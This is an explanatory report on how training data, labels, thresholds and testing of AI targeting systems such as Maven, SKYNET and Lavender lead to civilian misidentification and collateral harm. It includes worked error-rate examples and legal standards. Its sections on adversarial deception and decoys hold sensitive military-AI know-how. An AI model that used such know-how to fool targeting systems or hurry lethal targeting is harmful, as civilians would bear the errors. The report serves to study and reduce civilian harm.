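# How training data, objectives and testing affect civilian harm from AI targeting systems

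## How an AI targeting system works and how it can harm civilians

An AI targeting system is software that uses machine learning to detect, classify, rank or select possible targets of attack. Engineers give the software many examples of, say, rocket launchers instead of writing rules for recognising them, and the software adjusts itself until its answers match those in the examples. Some are decision-support systems, which recommend targets or supply information about them while a person decides whether to attack. Others are autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them.

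The best-known example is Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-assisted targeting platform, built by Palantir. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, about ten times what they could have managed before. How much software like this endangers civilians depends on the examples it was trained on, the errors its makers trained it to avoid, the records it processes, the score at which it flags a target and the tests it had to pass.

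### Project Maven

Project Maven began because US drones over the Middle East were recording far more video than analysts could watch. By 2019 there were more than 4 million hours of it (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, 2024). On 26 April 2017 the deputy secretary of defense, Robert Work, signed the founding memorandum, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017). In it, he ordered a new team to organise data labelling, build or buy algorithms, and fit them into existing military programmes in 90-day sprints. The team's first job was to detect and classify objects in drone video for the campaign against the Islamic State.

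The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that December that the Project Maven team had started with six members and that its software was already in use. A Pentagon news story from the same year, *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, describes a modest plan. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel in charge, spoke of 38 classes of object and hoped that one analyst might do two or three times as much work. He did not expect AI to select targets in combat "any time soon".

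Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. The platform has since expanded well beyond labeling video, and by 2024 the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. In the demonstrations that CSIS describes, a user uses one interface to pick an object the software has detected, compare the aircraft or missiles that could hit it, order the strike and watch the result.

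### From sensor to strike

The 2021 edition of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an attack on a newly found target into six steps, which overlap in practice: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, wrote *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* with the AI Now Institute to illustrate these steps and show what can go wrong. The case is fictional, but they say that advanced militaries already use the technology in it, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

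An army watching a town across the border uses software to scan satellite images for changes. In a month, the software flags twelve sites of unusual activity, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. At this stage, called detection, the software has found only a change in a scene or a patch of pixels that resembles a vehicle, and has not yet identified anything military. Maven marks a detection in live video with a yellow box around the object.

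Classification labels the object in a bounding box, for example as a truck, crate or adult male. The Air Force doctrine distinguishes a target's physical characteristics, which a sensor can detect, from its functional ones, meaning what it does and how. It warns that functional characteristics are difficult to determine, since direct observation seldom reveals them. Computer vision detects physical characteristics, but whether a truck or community centre may lawfully be attacked usually depends on its functional ones. In the Airwars story, the drone's software detects four people loading large boxes and classifies the people as military-aged males from their size and gait. The analyst, not the software, concludes that the boxes hold weapons.

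Nomination makes the object or person a candidate for attack. A phone enters the area around the community centre and sends a text, which machine translation renders as "launching soon". The system matches the phone to a 30-year-old man. Using his calls, social media contacts and camera sightings, it scores his likelihood of belonging to the enemy force at 7 out of 10, which is the cut-off. Machine learning produced both the translation and the score, and each output fed into the next judgement, so a mistranslation at the start would affect every later judgement.

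The next step, human approval, can be the longest of the six. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, staff check the target against the rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may fire), the law of war and the no-strike list of protected places. They estimate the collateral damage and choose a weapon, and someone with authority has to approve. Maven can use machine learning to propose and rank the aircraft or other weapons available for a strike. The fictional analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the score. Such a short deadline is plausible, since the doctrine accepts that staff may have to complete the targeting of a fleeting target in minutes. People in a hurry also tend to accept a machine's answer without checking it, which researchers call automation bias.

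During the attack, the force confirms that the target is hostile and passes the order to the weapon's operator. Afterwards, it uses drones and satellites to assess the result. Under the 2021 doctrine, this assessment is about whether the strike had the desired effect, which is not the same as whether it killed anyone else. A force that never checks for other deaths can record a mistaken strike as a success, and that error can enter the next model's training data. The 2026 revision adds requirements on mitigating and responding to civilian harm, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026).

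### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A false identification by a decision-support system kills someone only if a person acts on it, whereas the same error by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to an attack. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, call these the indirect and direct risks. They add that autonomous weapons operate only when a force carries out its mission, while decision-support systems are also used earlier, when staff draw up target lists.

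AI's influence on these earlier stages matters because most targeting work happens in them. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from IAPS, a policy institute critical of current safeguards, argues that the software has already shaped the choice before a human makes it. AI's role is also growing. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to Bloomberg's reading of internal documents, as relayed in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026).

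The line between the two kinds is blurry. The Congressional Research Service notes that governments have no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, and that the Pentagon's definition depends on the operator's role rather than the machine's sophistication. The same machine can therefore be either kind. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, although its maker's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. The Russian V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence reported in 2025, can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. Israel's Harpy drone was already hunting radar emitters this way in the early 1990s.

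### Training, validation and testing

A machine-learning model is, roughly, a very long formula with many adjustable numbers. It is trained on examples, each with a label that gives the intended answer, such as "tank" or "ambulance" for an image. The model produces an answer for each example, and a program measures how far that answer is from the label and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the gap. This is repeated over all the examples many times. The training objective is the quantity that training makes as small or as large as possible, and it is the only definition of success used in training. If people label water tankers as fuel trucks, the model will be trained to do the same. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, thousands of people were needed to label and sort Maven's early data, which leaves many opportunities for mistakes like this.

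A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them. Developers therefore hold back a second batch, the validation set, and use it to choose between versions of the model and to pick settings. One of those settings is the threshold, the score above which the system marks something as a target. Each choice fits the model slightly more closely to the validation set, so a fair estimate of its errors needs a third batch, the test set, which nobody uses until the end. This estimate holds only for conditions like those in the test set. If developers randomly split the frames of one drone video between the training and test sets, nearly identical frames end up in both, and the score is a poor guide to how well the model will work over a different town.

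Suppose a system examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military and lawful targets. The counts here are invented.

| | System marks it as a target | System does not mark it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicle | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Civilian vehicle | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The 40 civilian vehicles the system marked are false positives, and the 20 military vehicles it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of marked vehicles that are real targets, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of real targets that the system marks, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The base rate is the share of real targets among everything examined, here 10%.

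The system classified 940 of 1,000 vehicles correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 94% accuracy, but one in three of the vehicles it marked as targets was civilian. For the people in those vehicles, the figure that matters is precision, the share of marked vehicles that are real targets. Precision falls as real targets become rarer, even if the software stays the same.

### Two routes to civilian harm

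Misidentification means mistaking a civilian or a civilian object for a lawful target. Collateral harm is harm to civilians near a target that the attacker struck on purpose. Militaries caused both long before machine learning. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that favours wider use of these systems, cites NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. In both cases, forces with large staffs and elaborate procedures misidentified the target.

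Misidentification depends on the labels, the classifier, the threshold and the target records, which may be outdated, for example when a building that once housed soldiers now houses a clinic. Collateral harm depends on whether the system detects people near the target, on the damage estimate, and on the attacker's choice of weapon and timing. Even a system that identifies rocket launchers perfectly could therefore help to kill civilians nearby.

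Which error is more dangerous to civilians depends on what the software looks for. If it looks for targets, a false positive can expose a civilian to attack. A false negative is worse when the software looks for civilians, because if it misses three people in a courtyard, the estimate of collateral harm will be too low.

Speed makes both routes more dangerous. It leaves less time to check who or what the target is. The U.S. Air Force doctrine also warns that in hurried strikes, planners may give less thought to fuse settings and the direction of attack, or may divert an aircraft whose bombs do not suit the task. It lists collateral damage among the possible results.

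### The legal rules

The law of war does not forbid all harm to civilians, so judging whether harm was avoidable requires a standard. The main written standard is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but both accept the basic rules of distinction and proportionality as binding customary law.

Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Even allies do not fully agree on the wording, and NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, records a US reservation to its definition. When there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the protocol requires the attacker to treat them as one. A similar presumption covers places that normally serve civilians, such as homes and schools. This rule matters for an AI targeting system's middling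 scores, where there is some evidence that a person or place is a lawful target, but not much.

The rule of proportionality governs collateral harm. It prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions in attack applies to both routes to civilian harm. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive.

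Rules of engagement often also require positive identification, which Viveros Álvarez, on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains as reasonable certainty that the target is legitimate. Neither the protocol nor the phrase "reasonable certainty" specifies a percentage, so whoever sets a system's threshold has to choose one.

In the law of war, the rule against "unnecessary suffering" protects combatants and is separate from the rules that protect civilians. It prohibits weapons that injure soldiers more than any military purpose requires. The same reasoning was behind the 1868 ban on small exploding bullets.

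### The dispute over accuracy and speed

Supporters expect these systems to make fewer mistakes than people, who get tired and miss things. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019 and favours AI in target selection, told Task & Purpose that his command often left "a lot of information on the floor" because it had too few analysts. Cukor has said that before such software his people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software gathers the data, people have more time to assess it.

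Critics doubt that commanders will spend the time that way. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, they warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can check the targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Viveros Álvarez fears that AI will mass-produce targets while the operator merely presses a button, and argues that even a low error rate would then put thousands of civilians at risk.

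The published evidence is mostly about speed. The most quoted result is that about 20 soldiers with Maven matched the output of a cell of some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This result measures the staff needed, but not how many of the targets were correct. The head of the agency that ran Maven's computer vision has claimed that its models meet or exceed human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects, but recognising objects is only part of knowing whether an attack is lawful.

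A system with a lower error rate can still cause more wrong strikes if it lets a force attack more targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong target, from 10% to 5%, and lets a force strike 1,000 targets in the time it once needed for 100. Wrong strikes in that time rise from 10 to 50. But if the force would have struck all 1,000 targets anyway, over more weeks, wrong strikes fall from 100 to 50. The effect in a real war depends on whether the software merely speeds up a campaign or leads commanders to attack targets they would otherwise have left alone.

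## Training images and sensor data

An AI targeting system that works from video or satellite images learns from a training set of pictures in which people have marked the objects the software should find. Militaries gather most of these pictures while looking for enemies, so the sets contain many tanks and rocket launchers but few ambulances, aid convoys or children. This shortage of civilian examples is one of several faults in the data that can lead a model to mistake civilians for targets or miss them.

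### Collecting and labelling the images

When Project Maven started in 2017, its team already had several years of drone video. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the project in 2026, told The Wire China that the video was useless. She found that the recordings sat in cupboards and would not work with current systems. The team had to get permission from other units to collect new footage, for example from helicopters. It later had similar trouble at sea because the hard drives on the Navy's submarine-hunting aircraft were wiped after each mission, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book.

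Annotators go through the footage frame by frame, draw a box around each object and choose a name for it from a fixed list. Anything without a box usually counts as background in training. If the list has no entry for ambulances, an annotator can label one a truck, which trains the model to classify ambulances as trucks, or leave it unboxed, which trains the model to treat them as background.

One algorithm may need 10,000 accurately labelled images. Maven's first annotators were volunteers from the armed services, who labelled inconsistently and sometimes wrote expletives on the pictures in frustration. Companies took over, with mixed results. In July 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which had taken charge of Maven's computer vision, hired Scale AI for a year, according to NGA's *Contract Announcements*. Two months later NGA (2024) invited bids for a labelling contract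 worth up to $708 million over up to seven years. A startup called Enabled Intelligence won the contract, and agency officials told Breaking Defense that it was the US government's largest AI labelling project so far. Manson said in 2026 that the labels still had problems.

### Why the sets contain few civilians

Militaries rarely publish what is in their training sets, so the shortage of civilian examples is partly inferred from how the images are collected and labeled. Drones film where commanders expect to find the enemy, and they record civilian objects such as ambulances only by chance. Annotators then spend their time on the types of object that the customer wants the system to detect.

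Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, a platform built around millions of battlefield images, seems to fit this pattern. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) lists tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones among its contents. All of these are military, though a short list in a news story may omit smaller classes.

Children are even harder to include in training data. In the sharpest commercial satellite images, each pixel covers about 30 centimetres of ground, so an adult seen from above fills a pixel or two. Drone video shows more detail, but a crouching adult and a standing child can still look alike from overhead, so annotators may be unable to label them correctly.

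### What a model does with something it has rarely seen

Suppose a training set has 100,000 labeled vehicles, of which 50 are ambulances. A model that never identifies a vehicle as an ambulance would get only 0.05% of the vehicles wrong as a result. Training adjusts the model to reduce its total error, so the 50 ambulances hardly influence it. Getting slightly better at telling two common types of truck apart would reduce that total more than learning to recognize ambulances.

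Many classifiers produce a raw score for each class and turn the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of them all:

share of class i = e^(score i) / sum of e^(score) over all classes

Suppose a model's only classes are armoured carrier, civilian car and rocket launcher, and it receives a picture of an ambulance. If the raw scores are 4, 1 and 0, the percentages are 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7. Because "none of these" was not a possible answer, the 93.6% means only that this tall, boxy vehicle resembles an armoured carrier much more than it resembles the other two, not that it probably is one.

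Software that searches a whole scene can also classify objects as background, and it often does this with unfamiliar ones. If it classifies an ambulance as background, it won't flag the ambulance as a target, but any estimate of collateral harm that relies on the software will also leave the ambulance out.

Maven's early algorithms often put unfamiliar objects into familiar classes. In Somalia in 2017 they labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan a year later they labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings. More than half of the early detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026).

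### Gaps, wrong labels and false clues

Training images can also have gaps in their coverage of military objects. Maven's algorithms had trained on intact tanks, and in Ukraine they could not distinguish tanks whose turrets had been blown off, so the software could not help judge whether a strike had worked. A force that does not know it has destroyed a tank may fire at it again, and by then civilians may have returned to the area.

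Annotation errors do more damage when they follow a pattern. If tired annotators mislabel 5% of the minibuses at random, the other 95% still push the model towards the right answer. If every annotator labels minibuses as troop carriers, the training set has no correct labels to offset the error. Testing will not reveal it either if the same people labelled the test set, because the model's answer is marked correct each time it repeats their error.

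A model can also learn a misleading correlation, a clue that accompanies the right answer in the training images but has nothing to do with what the object is. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes how researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and an object-recognition algorithm classified it as an iPod. The algorithm had learned to use text as a clue because words often appear next to the things they name. Similarly, if most lorries in a military training set were inside army bases, a model could rate any lorry near fences and guard posts as more likely to be military, including one delivering food.

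Sometimes the sensor does not record the decisive feature. An infrared camera measures heat, so it may not show a red cross painted on a roof. In a hypothetical case from Popular Science, an infrared sensor picks up several radiators close together, and the software mistakes them for people. On boats with only one camera, Manson said, a drop of sea spray can disrupt tracking. More training images would not help in any of these cases, though a second sensor might.

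### New terrain and new seasons

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it is used in. Maven's models learned to find people and vehicles partly by their contrast with dusty yellow ground. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models' success rates fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle. In Ukraine the algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow, and detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30%.

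These reports do not define success. A fall in recall would mainly hurt the army using the software, while a fall in precision would endanger civilians. Manson said that in the Philippines the algorithms "couldn't recognize anything", which sounds more like a fall in recall.

### Deliberate deception

An enemy who knows which features a model relies on can fake or hide them. Popular Science describes an experiment in which a few strips of tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign led a Tesla in self-driving mode to accelerate to 85 mph. Decoys work on the same principle, and they fool people as well. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a Chinese exercise at the Zhurihe training grounds in which one side struck the other's decoy guns, exposed its own positions and lost more than half of its firing units.

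Military deception can harm civilians in at least two ways. A decoy near houses draws fire towards them. And if an army hides launchers under the covers of ordinary lorries, its opponent may retrain a model to flag such lorries, and the model will then flag more lorries that carry no launcher. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker quoted in Air Force Times, recommends autonomous targeting for large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged". Most armies camouflage what they can, so this condition considerably limits where autonomous targeting can be used.

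### The Air Force missile test

A US Air Force experiment is the best-known case of a targeting model that failed despite high confidence in its results. Later accounts, such as Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding*, trace back to a December 2021 Defense One article, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which is based on remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer.

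The experimental program did well in perfect conditions. Its first data came from a sensor searching at an angle for one surface-to-surface missile. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was then right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its own confidence was 90%. He blamed the people who had fed it the wrong training data.

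The program failed because it had seen too few images of missiles from above, where they look quite different than from the side. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, calls this brittleness and traces it to training sets with too many images from one vantage point and too few from other angles, distances and conditions. The Air Force cannot easily film Russian or Chinese missiles from every side, the way driverless-car companies can film more pedestrians. It often has plenty of one kind of image and almost none of the others, because nobody needed the others on the battlefield.

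The 25% is a rough figure. Simpson did not give the number of images, and the sensor, viewing angle and number of missiles all changed together, so his account does not show which change reduced accuracy most. He also did not say whether the errors were missed missiles or other objects marked as missiles. Only the second kind would put a passing lorry at risk. The result therefore cannot be used to estimate the error rate of systems in use. But it shows that a model's stated confidence can stay high after its accuracy has collapsed, so an operator who sees 90% on the screen has no warning of the drop.

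### The "known unknowns" argument

Someone who had looked through the Air Force's training images could have predicted that failure. Holland Michel (2021) argues in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), that no such check will catch some other failures. An autonomous system performs as intended only if the data it collects are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data its developers used. Battlefields are harsh and changeable, and some of the people on them are trying to deceive the system, so conditions there will always vary more than a limited sample can reflect. Developers can therefore be certain that some situations will fall outside the sample and that some of those will cause failures, but they cannot say what the failures will be.

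Soldiers know to check for errors that testing has revealed, such as a camera confusing trees with civilians. But if the radiators in Popular Science's example never came up in testing, soldiers would have no reason to doubt the system until after the shooting.

Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, write that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for harm from a technical fault that nobody could specifically have anticipated. But everyone knows that autonomous systems fail, and that may be reason enough to anticipate harm. A commander could then be at fault for using a system with no known defect.

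More recent evidence supports the claim that failures are certain. The Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point still holds that machine-learning algorithms are reliable only in surroundings consistent with their training, although this is a judgement, not a measurement. Since 2023 the US military has collected an enormous amount of imagery of Chinese vessels. Its software can now identify a Chinese destroyer, but Manson reported that accuracy was still well short of what anyone wanted. Self-driving cars still crash after years of driving in San Francisco. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI*, reports that an analysis of those crashes found four general types, including missed detections.

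The claim that failures are unforeseeable is weaker. Developers could easily have predicted that a model trained on deserts would struggle in jungle and snow, or that a war would produce tanks without turrets. The San Francisco crashes fall into recurring types, which suggests that developers can anticipate kinds of failure even if they cannot predict the next crash. Holland Michel's argument is strongest for the failures that remain after developers have tested for obvious changes in terrain, weather, viewing angle and damage. Developers who skipped those tests should not be able to excuse a failure as a known unknown.

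People make unpredictable mistakes too, although Holland Michel, in a statement from UNIDIR (2021), also called autonomous systems "unique" in having failures that are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". The US drone strike that killed ten civilians during the 2021 withdrawal from Kabul was carried out without Maven's help. On another occasion, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the area of a planned strike, and Maven later detected the man on the same video in under a second. In tests with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, however, human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. A better reason for special caution about software is that its mistakes repeat. When a model overlooks a shepherd, unlike when a tired analyst does, every copy of it will tend to overlook shepherds wherever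 the same conditions occur.

### Synthetic images and warnings about unfamiliar inputs

Developers can fill some gaps with synthetic images, which software generates from real ones. These could show the Air Force's missile from a hundred angles, or ambulances from several countries in snow, smoke and rubble. UNIDIR's *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2023) cites US Army research from 2020 on synthetic images for detecting people. But someone has to think of a variation before the software can generate it, so the method works only against failures that people can foresee. A model may also learn quirks of the synthetic images that real ones lack. There seems to be no public figure for how much synthetic images improve a targeting model in the field, or for how much they reduce the number of civilians it mistakes for targets.

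Another remedy is to have the system flag images unlike those it trained on and pass them to a person. A model converts each image into a list of numbers before it chooses a class, and a second program can measure how far that list is from the lists for the training images. The developer has to choose the distance beyond which an image is flagged. If it is too small, people have to check many ordinary images, and if it is too large, the system fails to flag unusual ones.

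A simpler version treats low confidence as the sign of an unfamiliar image. This would have helped little in the Air Force test, where confidence was 90%. Checks on individual detections also cannot flag an object the software never boxed, such as an ambulance it classified as background. This remedy, too, appears to have no public measurements on targeting systems in use.

### Retraining on local images

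Retraining on images from the place of use has better evidence behind it, though not much. When Maven's detection scores fell sharply in Ukraine, the US team collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain their algorithms. Manson reports that the scores "started to come back up" but gives no final figure. The retraining also took time, so a model is likely to perform worst in the opening days of a war, when commanders may be in the greatest hurry to use it.

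The team also narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. Yet long after its deployment there, Maven produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed. At that rate, a town of 100 square kilometres would yield 1,000 false detections, and someone would have to reject each one to keep it from becoming a candidate for attack.

### Ukraine's combat footage

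Ukraine has over 9,000 drones in the air, collecting many terabytes of footage from the war each day, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. The government widened access to this material in stages during 2026. In January it announced the Dataroom, a secure environment where Ukrainian defence companies can train and validate their algorithms, according to *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026). In March the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, offered allies a way to train models on "millions of annotated images" without receiving the sensitive data themselves, according to The Star's *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026).

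Britain became the first foreign partner in Avengers AI Labs in August. Up to 12 British companies may now train models on 5 million frames, provided the data stay inside Ukraine's protected system (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*). In June, *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (Zavadska, 2026) reported that more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war went into a separate training dataset for NATO and Ukrainian users. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) identifies the company behind that project as Enabled Intelligence, which also won the NGA's labelling contract.

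Developers who use such footage disagree about how much having more of it helps. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works in Ukraine, credits his system's performance partly to training on millions of videos. A drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", told Euromaidan Press that there is enough raw footage but too little that is clean and properly labelled. In his experience, good labels matter far more than a good model. A colleague known as "Jack" added that each task needs its own training and evaluation, because tracking a small drone at 200 metres by day is a different problem from tracking by heat at night.

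The main published result is a statement by Ukraine's defence ministry that systems trained on the Avengers data help to identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. This could mean that the systems find 70% of the targets present (recall), or that they contributed to 70% of the identifications soldiers made. In either case, the figure doesn't show how many civilian cars or people the systems marked as targets.

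Training on combat footage should reduce the failures Maven had with snow and wrecked tanks, at least in Ukraine. Using the same model over Taiwan or a Middle Eastern city would introduce another distribution shift. The footage may also do little to protect civilians. Most of the people a drone films near the front line are soldiers, so a model that classifies everyone as a soldier will seldom be wrong in training. If a force then uses that model over an inhabited town, it will wrongly classify almost every resident it detects as a soldier.

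## Labelling people as combatants

Sensors can detect rockets on a vehicle, but not whether a man in ordinary clothes belongs to an armed group. Under the law of war, whether he may be attacked depends on his role in the group or on whether he is taking part in the fighting. Software that rates people has to rely on data that can be recorded, mostly about their phones, contacts and movements. The two best-documented systems are SKYNET, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) tested on phone data from Pakistan in 2012, and Lavender, which Israel has used in Gaza.

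### Membership and its proxies

The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) says its analysts may designate people as targets if they belong to an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or directly participate in hostilities. This definition is hard to apply in Gaza, where Hamas also ran the government, with its own police and rescue services. An Israeli intelligence officer quoted in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) asked whether a man who draws no salary from Hamas but helps it "with all sorts of things" is an operative, and whether someone who has left still counts. Someone has to answer such questions before anyone can label a training example.

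The software then needs proxies, things it can measure that tend to go with membership. Yossi Sariel, who headed Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, wrote a 2021 book about building a "target machine" that suggested proxies such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. All of these have innocent explanations, which become more common in wartime. Bombing forces families to move, and people lose their phones or give them to relatives. A proxy that worked tolerably in peacetime can therefore fail during a war, when the system is meant to be used.

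Human Rights Watch objects that the law presumes people to be civilians, while a system like this gives each person a suspicion score. The objection is more serious if a high score is enough for an attack, because the presumption is then lost, than if analysts use the score only to choose which file to open next and can still presume that the person is a civilian.

### Positive-unlabelled learning

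Most classifiers learn from both positive and negative examples. An intelligence service has files on known militants but no list of confirmed civilians, only a large population that it has not investigated. Positive-unlabelled learning trains a model on such data. Medical records pose the same problem, as *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) points out. They list the diseases a patient has been diagnosed with, but a missing diagnosis does not prove that the patient is healthy.

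The central result comes from Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. Let x stand for everything the system has recorded about a person, "positive" for really being a militant and "labelled" for being on the list of known militants. To be on the list, a person must be a militant and the service must have found him out:

p(labelled | x) = p(positive | x) × p(labelled | positive, x)

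The vertical bar means "given". If every militant has the same chance, c, of being on the list, whatever his data look like, this becomes:

p(labelled | x) = c · p(positive | x)

An ordinary classifier can learn the probability that someone is on the list by treating everyone off the list as a negative example. Dividing its output by c gives the probability that the person is a militant. Suppose the service knows one militant in five, so c is 0.2. Someone with an estimated 10% chance of being on the list then has a 50% chance of being a militant. The ranking is right even if c is unknown, because dividing every score by the same number leaves the order unchanged.

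Developers can estimate c, the fraction of positives that are labelled, by averaging the model's scores on known positives it did not train on. In Elkan and Noto's simulation, with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points and a fifth of the positives labelled, the estimate was 0.1928, close to the true 0.2.

The result depends on every label being correct and on the labelled cases being a random sample of all positives. Known militants are not a random sample, because an intelligence service is more likely to know about commanders, people it has arrested before and people who talk on phones it monitors. One of +972's sources said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) write in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that when only some positives are labelled, they are often the ones that were easier to obtain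 or more obviously positive.

An example with invented numbers shows how much damage this can do. The service knows 20 of 60 militants, so c is one third.

| | Frequent contact with commanders | Little contact with commanders |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Militants | 20 | 40 |
| Militants on the list | 16 | 4 |
| Chance of being on the list | 16% | 4% |
| Estimated share of militants, after dividing by c | 48% | 12% |
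| True share of militants | 20% | 40% |

The model ranks the two groups in the wrong order, giving its highest scores to a group in which 80 of 100 people are civilians. These may be relatives, journalists and officials who have reasons to call a commander. The model has learned what makes militants known to the service rather than what distinguishes them from civilians.

Developers can correct for how the chance of being labelled varies with a person's features (x) if they know what that variation is. A military would need to know what share of its quiet, junior enemies it has never noticed, which is close to impossible. A partial remedy exists, because Bekker and colleagues found that allowing for a possible bias improved classifiers even when its exact form was unknown. Neither the NSA's slides nor Israel's public statements mention any such correction.

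Testing is also difficult because nobody can count false positives without knowing who the civilians are. Elkan and Noto tested their method on protein records, where researchers had already checked the 4,906 unlabelled records by hand and found 348 hidden positives. Doing the same for a population would mean investigating each person in the test sample, which is the slow work that such software is meant to save.

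### SKYNET

The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces leaked NSA slides from June 2012. The agency's staff started with a handful of phones belonging to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders and looked for other people who used phones in similar ways. They searched about 55 million phone identifiers seen in Pakistan, using 80 features that described travel and other habits.

They had seven known couriers. They held back one at a time, trained on the other six and checked whether the model found the missing one. For comparison they drew 100,000 random Pakistani phones and assumed that none belonged to a courier. NSA's *SKYNET* slides give the share of these phones that each model wrongly flagged when set to find half of the couriers:

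| Model | Training examples | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average courier | Known couriers | 20% |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | Known couriers | 0.18% |
| Random forest | Known couriers, plus phones from intelligence reports | 0.008% |

The last figure, 0.008%, amounts to 4,400 of the 55 million phones. At 0.18%, it would be 99,000. If Pakistan had 100 such couriers (the true number is unknown), the best model would have found 50 of them, and only about one in 90 flagged phones would have belonged to a courier.

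Those rates are unreliable. With seven couriers, finding one more or one fewer changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points. Treating random Pakistanis as innocent probably introduced little error, since couriers are so rare that 100,000 random phones would include hardly any. The choice of positive examples was a bigger problem. To get more of them, staff searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the phones with "interesting" travel patterns. This favoured couriers who travelled the way analysts expected, and travel was also one of the model's main inputs.

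The highest-scoring phone among those that had been to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, a journalist. The slide lists him as both an Al Jazeera employee and a member of a terrorist group. A reporter who covers militants may well travel to the same places as their couriers, and the model had no feature recording why someone travelled.

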